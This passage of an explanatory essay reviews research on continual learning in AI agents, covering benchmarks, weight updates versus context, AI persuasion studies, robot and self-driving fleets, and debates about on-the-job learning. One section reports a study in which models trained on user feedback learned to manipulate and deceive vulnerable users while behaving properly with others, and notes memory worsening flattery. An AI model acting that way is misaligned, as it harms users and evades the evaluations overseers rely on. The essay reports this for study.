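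All of these agents improved with experience, on average. The best captured an average of 25% of the available gain, but nearly half of that came from sales forecasting, and the average falls to 16% without that task. In sales forecasting, an agent can save each year's figures before the company discards them, so part of the gain comes from good record-keeping.

Dedicated memory systems generally did worse than plain context. The exception is Mem0, which matched plain context on gain when both used GPT-5.4, though it earned less reward. It did better than plain context on the database and software tasks and worse on the other four. The 95% margins are wide (±3.6 points for the top system's gain and ±9.1 for that of plain context with GPT-5.4), so the order of the first few rows is unreliable. The true margins are probably even wider, because the researchers ran each system without experience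 only once per task.

Sometimes experience made an agent much worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of poker winnings) when it played every hand afresh, but only 115 when it kept its notes. Its opponents changed during the sequence, and advice that works against a player who never folds loses money against one who folds too often.

The 25.4% also understates how well the best system learned, because 100% is unattainable. Full marks require 40 correct answers with no exploratory queries on the database task, and on radio monitoring they require an agent to report, from the first scan onward, channels that hardly transmit until much later. A human score would show how much of the remaining 75% is achievable, but Asawa and colleagues don't report one.

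The models date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Asawa cautions that the sequences may be too short to show the limits of plain context, and he doesn't regard plain context as the eventual solution. He prefers models designed from the start to keep changing their weights after release.

### Holding on to wrong beliefs

Asawa and colleagues describe a common failure in which an agent forms a wrong belief early and keeps it, even when feedback shows its answers are wrong. For example, an agent might decide from the office products that all prices are in dollars, and then overstate every electronics price a hundredfold. They don't say how often this happens.

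In one detailed example, an agent in the disease task had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, and its current data covered only eight of them. It had seen useful evidence about the other 28 in earlier studies, but it wrongly decided that those groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same three numbers.

The other agent changed its forecasts too readily. It concluded from its score on a sales forecast that it had predicted too many sales in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year for a bed frame. When its score then fell slightly, from 0.945 to 0.936, it forecast 321 sales, rising to 580 over five years. A person would probably have chosen a forecast between the two.

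The researchers split each system's gain into two parts to see which fault dominates: the gain on the first problem after conditions change, when the agent has only its older experience, and the gain on the problems after that. GPT-5.4 with plain context gained almost nothing on the first problems. It adapted to current conditions but carried little over to new ones.

### A professional exam that allows one retry

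*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, covers far more kinds of work and newer models. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks. Each task is a series of five assignments from one job, and each assignment builds on the ones before. In one task, a chip-design team uses an old version of a processor core. The agent works out which later fixes matter, measures a known bug, adapts the fixes, checks them for security and writes a notice for customers.

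An assignment has about 27 criteria on average, and the agent must meet all of them to unlock the next assignment. Any assignments it doesn't reach count as failures. The agent's weights stay frozen, but it keeps its notes and skills as it moves through all 120 ladders in a fixed order.

The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished 23.3% of the ladders. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of the assignments. For these scores, agents that failed an assignment were told which broad category of criteria they had missed and got one more try. Across 17 combinations of model and software, the feedback and second try raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points over a single try.

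The 5.3-point difference reflects the effect of feedback and a second attempt, not learning in CL-Bench's sense, because the agent keeps its notes in both settings. Feedback on a failed assignment can help the agent pass it on a retry without helping it on later assignments. Passing on the retry also unlocks the next assignment, which makes the effect of the retry look larger.

The headline scores can't settle the matter either. Suppose an agent learned nothing and had the same chance p of passing every assignment it reached. It would finish a ladder with probability p⁵, so a completion rate of 23.3% implies that p is about 0.75. The share of all assignments passed would then be

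(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵) / 5 ≈ 45%

That is close to the actual 47.7%, so an agent that never learned could have produced much the same result. This doesn't prove that the agent learned nothing, because the later assignments are meant to be harder and an agent might need to learn just to keep its pass rate steady.

A better test would be to run the same assignments with the agent's notes erased and compare the scores. The exam already lets researchers start a ladder at any assignment with the necessary files in place, so this should be fairly easy.

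### Context and weight updates side by side

The November 2026 study by Mirtaheri and colleagues, at Apple and the University of California, San Diego, tested weight updates, which CL-Bench didn't. They used Qwen3.5-9B and 109 tasks in four settings: fixing a software project, managing files through apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and correcting database queries. They scored each task before the agent could learn from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

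The agent could learn by keeping transcripts of past attempts in context. The best version of this method kept only successful attempts and stopped adding them when space ran out. The agent could also learn by updating an adapter, either through reinforcement learning with GRPO or through self-distillation from a teacher that was given a successful attempt or the feedback.

| Method | Software | Files | Laboratory | Database | Average success |
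|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Self-distillation only | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| GRPO only | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context only | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Most of the improvement came from context. The extra 2.2 points from GRPO are only slightly larger than the statistical noise in the two averages, but GRPO also raised the average under the three other ways of choosing transcripts, so the benefit is probably real. On the database task, which had twice as many problems as the others, GRPO alone did slightly better than context alone. Weight updates may therefore become more useful as experience builds up, though one task is weak evidence for that.

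The agent also learned shortcuts from the transcripts. It stopped looking up things it already knew, which saved time, but it also stopped checking its work. In one example, it had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. With transcripts alone, it asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted. When it was also trained with GRPO, it calculated the correct $29.75 and checked the payment requests before submitting. The GRPO-trained version succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 of 16 for the version with only transcripts.

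This setting suits GRPO because the agent makes 16 attempts at a time and an automatic grader scores each one, whereas a deployed assistant usually gets one attempt and no grade.

### When weight updates won easily

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, got the opposite result in June. Their system collects an agent's conversations while the agent is in use, trains an adapter on them in the background and loads the new version without interrupting service. It learns from one attempt per situation, as a deployed agent would have to, and makes up for the lack of data by reusing each conversation in up to 50 updates.

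In the test, Qwen3-8B had to obey several complicated rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. There were 100 scenarios in five groups, and the researchers measured how often the final defender kept to the rules across all of them:

| Method | Rules kept |
|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% |
| Examples in context | 24.1% |
| Reinforcement learning (the better of two methods) | 49.0% |
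| Self-distillation | 75.2% |

Self-distillation was by far the best method in this study, although it had slightly lowered average success in the Apple study. So the difference between the two studies' results isn't simply about whether experience is better stored in the weights or in the context.

The most likely explanation is that the agents had different things to learn. An agent that fixes software benefits from knowing where the files are, which it can read in a transcript. Resisting manipulation is more like a habit. A record of past attacks may not help much against an attacker who has changed tactics, and it also fills the model's input with messages designed to mislead it.

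The quality of the teacher probably matters too. A model told which rule it broke can easily see what it should have said, but a model told only that three software tests failed may have no better idea of how to fix the program than before. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that their self-teacher may also have passed on the shortcuts that come from relying on context.

Fallah and colleagues also used an older model and trained on each experience many times, while the Apple study tried four ways of managing the context and reported the best. Nobody has yet run both systems on both sets of tasks, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

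### Different changes call for different learning

In July 2026, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues) tested eight methods under several kinds of change, mostly on Qwen3-8B. No method was best at everything.

When the model studied three unrelated subjects in turn, using a method that rewrites its instructions, it improved quickly on finance questions but lost almost all of that gain when it moved on to biology. Self-distillation was the only method that left the model at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

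The results were very different when facts changed. The researchers used monthly versions of Wikipedia to find facts that had been updated and others that had stayed the same. Self-distillation did poorly at teaching the model the new facts, and the score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers' version used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which pulled the student back towards its old answers. Rewriting the instructions taught the model the most new facts but damaged its knowledge of some old ones. GRPO taught it some of the changes without this damage.

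GRPO did badly at predicting from company filings whether a share price would rise. It needs a reliable reward, but even a good prediction about share prices often turns out wrong, so GRPO sometimes reinforced the wrong answer. Self-distillation changed the model more conservatively and did better on future years.

Harrington and colleagues also tested agents on chains of steps in a simulated email account, where each step depended on the one before. A playbook of lessons raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Every system still failed almost all ten-step chains.

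A deployed assistant would face all of these situations in the same week. A firm might change its prices, a new client might want a different kind of report, and some of the feedback might be wrong. The developer would have to combine several methods and find a way to choose the right one for each lesson. The evidence on weight updates all comes from small models, so the balance between methods could be different for the largest ones.

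### What nobody has measured yet

These experiments are short compared with a job. The longest sequence in CL-Bench is 120 hands of poker. An analyst might take a day or two to answer 40 database questions, far less than Patel's six months. The Apple study did not test general abilities, and CLaaS measured forgetting only on earlier scenarios of the same kind.

The experiments also protect agents from the consequences of their mistakes. In CL-Bench, every poker hand starts with a full stack of chips and every software bug comes with a fresh copy of the project. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, in which an agent learns throughout one uninterrupted lifetime. Nobody tells it when one task ends and another begins, and the environment never resets, so an assistant that deleted a customer's records would still be dealing with the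 results months later.

All of these tests follow one learner at a time, which is the largest gap in the evidence for Steinhardt's projection. Tablan and colleagues have come closest so far to testing shared learning, by swapping notes between two models.

CL-Bench's method would extend naturally to many copies. Researchers could give 100 copies different questions about the same large database, pool what they learned through notes or weight updates, and then test each copy on new questions. The gain from pooling would be

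pooling gain = r(everyone's experience) − r(the copy's own experience)

They could also compare the pooled copies with a single copy that had answered all the questions in order. The difference would directly measure how much learning is lost when copies work in parallel, which is the subject of premise 3.

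## Persuasion, new data types and physical skills as test cases

Nobody has measured how much a large population of copies gains from pooling what they learn, but Steinhardt named skills he expected to see, and we can check whether they have appeared. He thought a model that talked to millions of people could become extremely good at manipulating them. He expected general models to learn from data that people can't easily read, such as network traffic and brain scans. He was more cautious about physical skills, because robot data is expensive and evolution has had a long time to make people good at handling things. If a skill has appeared, we still need to know whether copies learned it during deployment, since developers can also produce skills by ordinary training.

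### Practising on millions of people

Steinhardt argued that con artists are good at tricking people because they have practised on hundreds of victims. He thought that a model could become far more skilled than any human if it used its conversations with millions of people to learn about manipulation.

AI systems now beat skilled people at persuasion, at least in text chats. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a person or an AI that argued for it. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

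| Human persuaders | Increase in agreement over control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Laypeople who did best in a tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. The group included four world champions, and the debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations.

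In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3p, compared with 6.6p for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

So AI can now persuade people, but its skill seems to rely more on making many claims quickly than on a con artist's tricks. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing which claims were false.

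At equal speed, then, these models argue about as well as a coached debating champion. That is impressive, but it falls short of the deep insight into people that centuries of practice might bring. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Hackenburg and colleagues used commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and told them to rely on facts and evidence. They didn't report training any of the models to persuade. Developers may have used some customer conversations in the models' original training, so deployment could have contributed to the results. But a fast writer with wide knowledge would probably get the same results without practicing on users.

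Practice may also matter less for persuasion than the con artist comparison suggests. The professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, yet they did no better than the tournament laypeople, who had practised on 13. (This is a little unfair to the canvassers, who normally work face to face.)

### What pooled conversations added

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested something close to Steinhardt's idea in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They trained a model to predict which replies would persuade people, using 56,283 conversations in which an AI had tried to change people's political opinions. The persuading AI then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. At about nine minutes each, the 56,283 conversations add up to almost a year of non-stop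 talk, which a million copies talking at once would collect in 30 seconds.

| Method | Added persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Choosing among drafts, open Llama models | 2.32 points |
| Choosing among drafts, commercial models | 0.63 points |
| Fine-tuning Llama models on about 9,000 successful conversations | 0.26 points, within the margin of error |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 points |

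A year of pooled experience therefore made the Llama models more persuasive by about as much as one good instruction did for the average model. It helped the commercial models much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to matter. The researchers think their method understates what such training could achieve, and updating the persuader's weights on far more conversations might well work better. The gain still made a small open model, with 8 billion weights, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

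This experiment had a training signal that deployed chatbots lack, because participants reported their opinions before and after each conversation. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) instead uses simulated people whose beliefs the training program can check during the conversation. Models trained this way did better than models rewarded only for the final result, and they learned to find out why a person held a view before arguing against it. However, the simulated people were other language models, and real people may respond differently.

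A developer would also have to choose what to reward. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated. Training a model to change opinions might therefore do little to make it better at fundraising.

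Advertising provides a huge amount of real feedback on behaviour. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used clicks to train a 7-billion-weight model that rewrites advertisers' text. Meta compared ads that differed only in wording, trained a scoring model to predict which wording got more clicks, and used its scores as the reward. The data covered about 5.5 million ad texts with at least 2,000 views each, or more than 11 billion views in total. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers, those using the new model got a 6.7% higher click rate than those using a model trained to imitate good ads. The advertisers' click rate had averaged 2.7% before the test, so the gain is about two extra clicks per thousand views.

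This is worth a lot of money to Meta, but it is a modest gain from 11 billion views. It also isn't quite shared learning, because people wrote the ads in the training data. Meta could change that by also training on the results of the model's own ads.

Larger gains might come with unwanted behaviour. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that models trained on ratings from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Averaging the lessons from a million conversations wouldn't remove this habit, because the model can learn when to use it, and a test on typical users would miss it. Personal memories could make the targeting easier. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of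 a user sometimes made its flattery worse.

As of December 2026, there is no published case of a chatbot getting better at manipulating people by pooling what its copies learned in deployment. But a company that rewarded its model for donations or sales would have the right kind of data to try this, and the model wouldn't need to be very persuasive in each conversation if it talked to enough people.

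### New kinds of data

Steinhardt's examples of unfamiliar data were molecular structures, network traffic, low-level machine code, astronomical images and brain scans. He expected a general model trained on such data to develop an intuitive grasp of subjects with which people have little direct experience. This prediction depends on what data developers include in training. Deployment was never likely to help much, because few people give chatbots data such as recordings of their network traffic.

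Specialist models now exist for all five. The research organisation FutureHouse released ether0, a language model for chemistry, in 2025. It was trained with reinforcement learning on about 640,000 chemistry problems in which molecules are written as strings of characters. Meta's LLM Compiler (2024) learned from 546 billion tokens of assembly language and the intermediate code that compilers produce. AION-1 (2025) learned from more than 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars. Prima, from the University of Michigan, learned from about 220,000 MRI studies of the brain and spine, together with radiologists' reports.

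Models have done less well with network traffic. Papers on several models reported excellent results at identifying encrypted traffic, but in 2025 Yuqi Zhao and colleagues found that much of this success came from flawed tests. Packets from the same connection were in both the training and the test data, so a model could recognise the connection without understanding the traffic.

General models are still some way behind the projection. Leading chatbots mainly handle text, images, sound and video. A user can upload a picture of a brain scan, but one flat slice contains much less information than the full three-dimensional scan. In January 2026, Google started to narrow this gap by releasing MedGemma 1.5, a medical version of its open Gemma model, which accepts full three-dimensional CT and MRI scans.

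Adding a data type is fairly easy if it can be written as text. The developer simply continues training, as Meta did with machine code. Other data takes more work:

1. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns the raw signal into lists of numbers that capture its important features.
2. A small connecting network translates those lists into the form the language model uses for words.
3. The developer trains the connector on examples paired with text, such as scans with reports.
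4. The developer fine-tunes the language model on questions and answers about the new data.

The last two steps can take relatively little data and compute. LLaVA, a 2023 language model that can discuss images, used about 595,000 captioned pictures to train the connector and 158,000 examples for fine-tuning. The training took less than a day on eight chips. But LLaVA started with an encoder that OpenAI had already trained on 400 million captioned images. Far fewer brain scans with reports exist, and network packets don't come with captions at all.

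Raw volume doesn't solve this. Steinhardt thought astronomy would soon produce exabytes of data a day, which may be true of the unprocessed signals from future radio telescopes. But the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in 2025, collects about 20 terabytes a night. At that rate, it would need 137 years to collect one exabyte, and many of the images would show the same patches of sky.

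Shared learning could help with some of this later. If hospitals used one model to read scans and reported the eventual diagnoses, its developer would get the paired data it needs. The obstacles would be consent and the effort of matching each scan to a result that might take months to arrive.

### Robots that share experience

Robots were pooling experience before large language models existed. In 2016 Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google described a group of between 6 and 14 robot arms that learned to pick objects out of bins. A neural network predicted from the camera image whether a proposed movement would end in a successful grasp. After each attempt, the system checked whether the gripper was holding anything and labelled the attempt automatically. The system trained this one network on attempts from all the arms, then used it to control every arm.

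Over two months, the arms made about 800,000 attempts in roughly 3,000 robot-hours. They failed on 18% of grasps, compared with 34% for a version that looked once, then moved without correcting itself. A 2018 successor, QT-Opt, showed how much recent experience can matter. After training on 580,000 stored attempts from seven robots, it could pick up 87% of unfamiliar objects. Another 28,000 attempts, made with the model as it improved, raised this to 96%.

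Identical arms are an easy case for premise 3. A harder case is Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 collaboration between Google DeepMind and many universities that combined over a million recorded attempts from 22 types of robot. A model trained on the mixture succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than models that individual labs had built for their own robots from small datasets. Where a lab had plenty of data, the mixture helped only when the researchers used a much larger model. People had controlled the robots remotely in most of the recordings, so the project mostly pooled human demonstrations rather than what robots had learned from their own work.

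Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, came closer to on-the-job learning in November 2025 with a model called π*0.6. It starts from human demonstrations and then practises:

1. Robots attempt the task, and a person takes over when one is about to fail.
2. A second network learns to estimate, from any moment in an attempt, how far the robot is from success.
3. The training program marks each action as good or bad according to whether it improved that estimate.
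4. The main model trains on all the actions together with their labels, and in use it gets the instruction to produce good ones.

The second network helps with premise 5 because it gives feedback throughout a long task instead of only at the end. On the hardest tasks, this practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. The gains were much larger than those Cursor reported for its coding agent, and they came from only hundreds of attempts per round. But the company trained a separate version for each job, such as making coffee or folding laundry, so the result provides little evidence about combining many skills in one model.

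Physical wear adds a problem that software copies don't have. If a gripper loosens, a robot that keeps learning may adjust to it, and the adjustment could be wrong for every other robot in the fleet. *Physical AI* (2026), an October monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has a section on learning from operation without hiding such hardware drift. It also lists continual improvement in the real world among the field's current challenges.

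### Self-driving fleets and teenagers

Cars are the largest example of pooled physical experience. Waymo's robotaxis record what they encounter, and the company uses the recordings to train and test new software before updating the fleet. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from August 2025, notes that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's cars had logged millions of hours and were still progressing towards driving on motorways and in snow. Waymo began carrying public passengers on motorways that November.

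Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a human at the wheel by September 2025. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is about 5 million hours, or 50,000 times what the teenager needs. These figures exclude billions of miles driven in simulation.

The ratio exaggerates how badly the cars learn. A teenager starts lessons with 16 years' experience of seeing and moving around, and knows that a child may follow a ball into the road. New drivers are also among the most dangerous on the road. Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and no teenager reaches that standard in 100 hours.

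Many of the miles also serve to measure safety. In 2024 there were about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. Suppose a fleet has had no fatal accidents and wants to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below that. It needs

3.0 / (1.2 per 100 million miles) = 250 million miles

where 3.0 comes from the fact that a fleet expecting three deaths would have only a 5% chance of seeing none. Even a perfect driver would have to cover that distance to prove it.

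More miles don't automatically make a better driver, either. By late 2025, Tesla's customers had driven over 6 billion miles with its assisted-driving software, almost 50 times Waymo's driverless total, but they still had to supervise it. The companies use different sensors and maps, so this is weak evidence about learning, but it suggests that a huge volume of ordinary driving isn't enough on its own.

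Rare situations are harder to learn from because even a large fleet encounters few of them. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo sent out a software update to fix the problem, and the district recorded more cases afterwards. The update reached every car, as premise 6 requires, but it didn't fully work. A learner driver who makes this mistake usually needs an instructor to explain it only once.

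## Is the lack of on-the-job learning a major bottleneck?

Office workers pick up lessons like the one about school buses all day, often after hearing them once. Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI can't take over most office jobs until it can do the same. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, drew on more than a hundred hours of trying to build tools for his podcast out of language models. They could tidy a transcript, choose clips or help to write an essay, and he rated them five out of ten. What bothered him was that they stayed at five. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which Patel later described as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.) His argument goes like this:

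- Much of a worker's value comes from what the worker learns on the job.
- Current models can't learn that way.
- Neither longer context windows nor more training beforehand can make up for it.
- Broad automation therefore has to wait until someone solves continual learning.

He estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have gone away. He returned to the subject in December 2025 and in June and August 2026, and revised some of his views.

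### How much of a job people learn by doing it

Patel says people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and find small improvements as they practise. His editors got very good by noticing what his audience liked.

Patel's best example comes from *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses the point, because each lab prepares its slides differently and nobody will pay for a separate training run for every small task like this. A new technician can learn the task from a colleague and then move on to the day's other judgements.

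Local knowledge can help a lot. In a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's code as the people who normally maintained it.

But even if experience makes workers more valuable, the lack of it may not be what holds AI back. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2025 that AI failed at most useful tasks for other reasons. He said agents couldn't match a programmer who had three hours, mostly because they got confused or were bad at acting on their own. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a point-by-point reply to the first essay. Greenblatt's objection was good at the time but is weaker now, because agents can complete much longer tasks. As their other faults shrink, their lack of experience in a particular workplace matters more.

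Mowshowitz objects that companies would redesign work around what models can do. The firm in Leeds, for instance, could give up its house style and use a standard invoice that needs no experience to fill in. This would work for a lot of administration, but not for Patel's editors, whose job is to know what his audience likes.

Mowshowitz also points out how much training people need. He accepts an estimate from Claude Opus that people spend an hour learning for every two hours they work, with a little under half of the learning happening on the job. An American doctor needs four years of college, four of medical school and four of residency. Hardly any company has put comparable effort into preparing a model for one role, so the five out of ten that Patel got may be due as much to limited preparation as to the model itself.

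### The saxophone lesson

Patel illustrates why instructions are a poor substitute for practice by imagining a way of teaching the saxophone. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes get. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel makes the queue of students infinite and has them write the notes themselves. He still thinks no text would let the next student play well on the first try.

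Mowshowitz isn't so sure. A model can read far more notes than a student can, build tools and hand parts of the job to other copies. The teacher can also send in the same student, in the same state, as often as necessary. He says that with enough work and the right equipment, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly.

That reply changes the problem, since the program would play the saxophone. Patel is right about the saxophone, but it is close to the worst case for written instructions because breath and finger control are hard to describe. A large part of office work is already text.

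Patel's experience of editing essays with a model is a fairer test. He rewrites its bad paragraphs and tells it what he changed. After about four paragraphs its suggestions become useful, but when the session ends it loses what it learned about his style. Mowshowitz suggests saving the rewritten paragraphs and including them in the input next time. This would probably recover most of the benefit, and even fifty paragraphs would take up only a small part of a modern context window. Patel complains that Claude Code sometimes undoes an optimisation after compaction because the summary leaves out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggests writing the reason in a code comment, as programmers do for each other.

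Current models can learn on the job to some extent. The best agent in CL-Bench captured about a quarter of the available gain with its weights frozen. But it's easy to defend the claim that they learn much less than a good employee does over six months. Andrew Lampinen, whose team compared learning from context with learning through weights, notes in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that a growing number of people see continual learning as one of the areas where the gap between humans and AI is largest.

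### Whether a longer context would be enough

Patel fairly describes the opposing view in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so inefficient learning during training hardly matters. The important factor is how fast the model learns within a session, and that has been improving. If new employees take six months to become productive, perhaps a future context window could hold six months of experience.

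Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, holds roughly this view. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he argues that continual learning, as Patel describes it, doesn't matter for the path AI is on. He calls it a "nerd snipe", a puzzle that clever people can't resist, and expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway. He thinks someone will eventually solve continual learning, but expects the result to be a new type of AI.

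Two people at Anthropic were also optimistic. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". He didn't say what the evidence was, so outsiders can't give it much weight. Sholto Douglas, a prominent researcher at the company, predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

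Patel replies that six months of work don't currently fit in a model's context window, and that models use very long inputs imperfectly. He adds that a model can't keep storing more keys and values as it learns from more and more users. This last point is a problem for shared learning, but not for an assistant that serves one firm.

His more interesting answer is that people compress what they learn, which helps them generalise. A video editor has a sense of what works that she can apply to a video unlike any she has seen, even though she doesn't remember every cut she ever made. A model with a long context has a record of the cuts, but must work out what they have in common again each time. In *LEAPS*, some models got worse at finding patterns as they read more examples, which supports Patel. But this result is about models from 2026 and doesn't show a permanent limit.

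### Byrnes's argument against learning from context

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks there is a permanent or nearly permanent limit. He argues this in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* and the discussion below it.

Suppose a game-playing agent trains while it plays, changing its weights over millions of steps. A developer records its moves and trains a language model to predict them. The language model's weights stop changing when its training ends. To keep imitating the agent, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it calculates while it reads. Byrnes thinks this is impossible. The model has learned what the agent did at various stages without acquiring the process that made the agent better. Human writing is also a record left by learners whose brains kept changing, so training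 on it wouldn't give a model the human way of learning either.

Byrnes illustrates the limits of context with a thought experiment. He imagines training a language model on text with linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) and everything that depends on it removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He strongly predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that the books don't cover or develop the subject further.

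His reason is that the work has to happen in order. A model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have calculated. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A human student works through this chain over weeks, and her brain changes as she learns, so she can eventually read a sentence that meant nothing to her at the start. The model's weights are the same on every token, so it has to work through the whole chain from scratch in a single pass through its layers every time.

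One commenter replied that a model can write down its intermediate conclusions and read them back. If it has 80 layers and writes 1,000 tokens, the calculation can be up to 80,000 steps deep. If the model wrote a good explanation of matrices early on, its first layers could also use it immediately when processing later text. Byrnes answered that such notes only make the textbook longer, and that if no textbook can explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that has never seen a matrix, adding the model's own notes won't help.

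The commenter conceded that current models would fail the test, but thought reinforcement learning might teach a future model to write explanations suited to itself. That seems possible, because training could test an explanation on the model thousands of times and keep the version that worked, which a textbook's author has never been able to do with a reader.

Nobody has run the experiment, but the Kalamang results are what Byrnes would expect, since the models seem to have made little use of the book's grammar lessons. He also says mathematicians seem to agree that language models haven't come up with useful new concepts. Models have since proved many new theorems, which counts against him a little, though a new proof doesn't always need a new concept.

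Even if Byrnes is right, few jobs resemble the linear algebra test. An assistant deployed at an accounting firm already has the concepts of an invoice, a tax year and an angry client, but lacks the details of that firm. The same commenter argued that even AI research might need few ideas that models don't already have. Byrnes's argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a frozen model could build a new science from its notes, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could do office work.

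He allows that a system might learn continually if software gathered data and kept training the model's weights, but he would credit the software and the training for that, not imitation. He doesn't say whether this would work. SEAL and self-distillation attempt roughly the same thing on a small scale.

### Whether more training beforehand would be enough

Developers could instead teach models every skill before release. They already pay for many simulated workplaces where models practise using a browser or building a financial model in Excel.

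Patel thinks this can work only for what he calls grindable tasks, where a program can check the result and the developer can run the same attempt thousands of times from the same starting point. The repetition is necessary because models need so many tries. Coding qualifies because a thousand agents can each get an identical copy of a project with a missing feature. Shopping on Amazon doesn't, because Amazon would detect a thousand agents going through the same checkout and block them. Patel considers this an underrated reason why progress on computer use, where an agent works with ordinary websites and programs, has been so much slower than progress on coding and mathematics.

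Computer use is weak evidence for the theory, as Patel partly admits. Models also have far less high-quality visual data than text to train on, and video fills the context window faster. Progress on short tasks hasn't been especially slow either. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, Anthropic reported 61.4% for its best model in September 2025, up from 42.2% four months earlier. Patel expects agents to make rapid progress once AI can build accurate copies of common websites for them to practise on.

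His test of a long computer task was doing tax returns, because an agent might work for hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. Mowshowitz replies that a developer can break the job into pieces, such as finding a receipt or filling in a box, and check each one. He adds that people may hold AI to a higher standard than their accountants can meet, as when an accountant at a prestigious firm left the city tax off his return.

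Building a company or winning an election is harder to break into parts, and nobody can replay it. Patel asks what training environment could make an AI as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson. Developers are betting that enough practice on replayable tasks will produce a general ability to plan and learn that the model could use anywhere. Patel reasonably calls this an open question.

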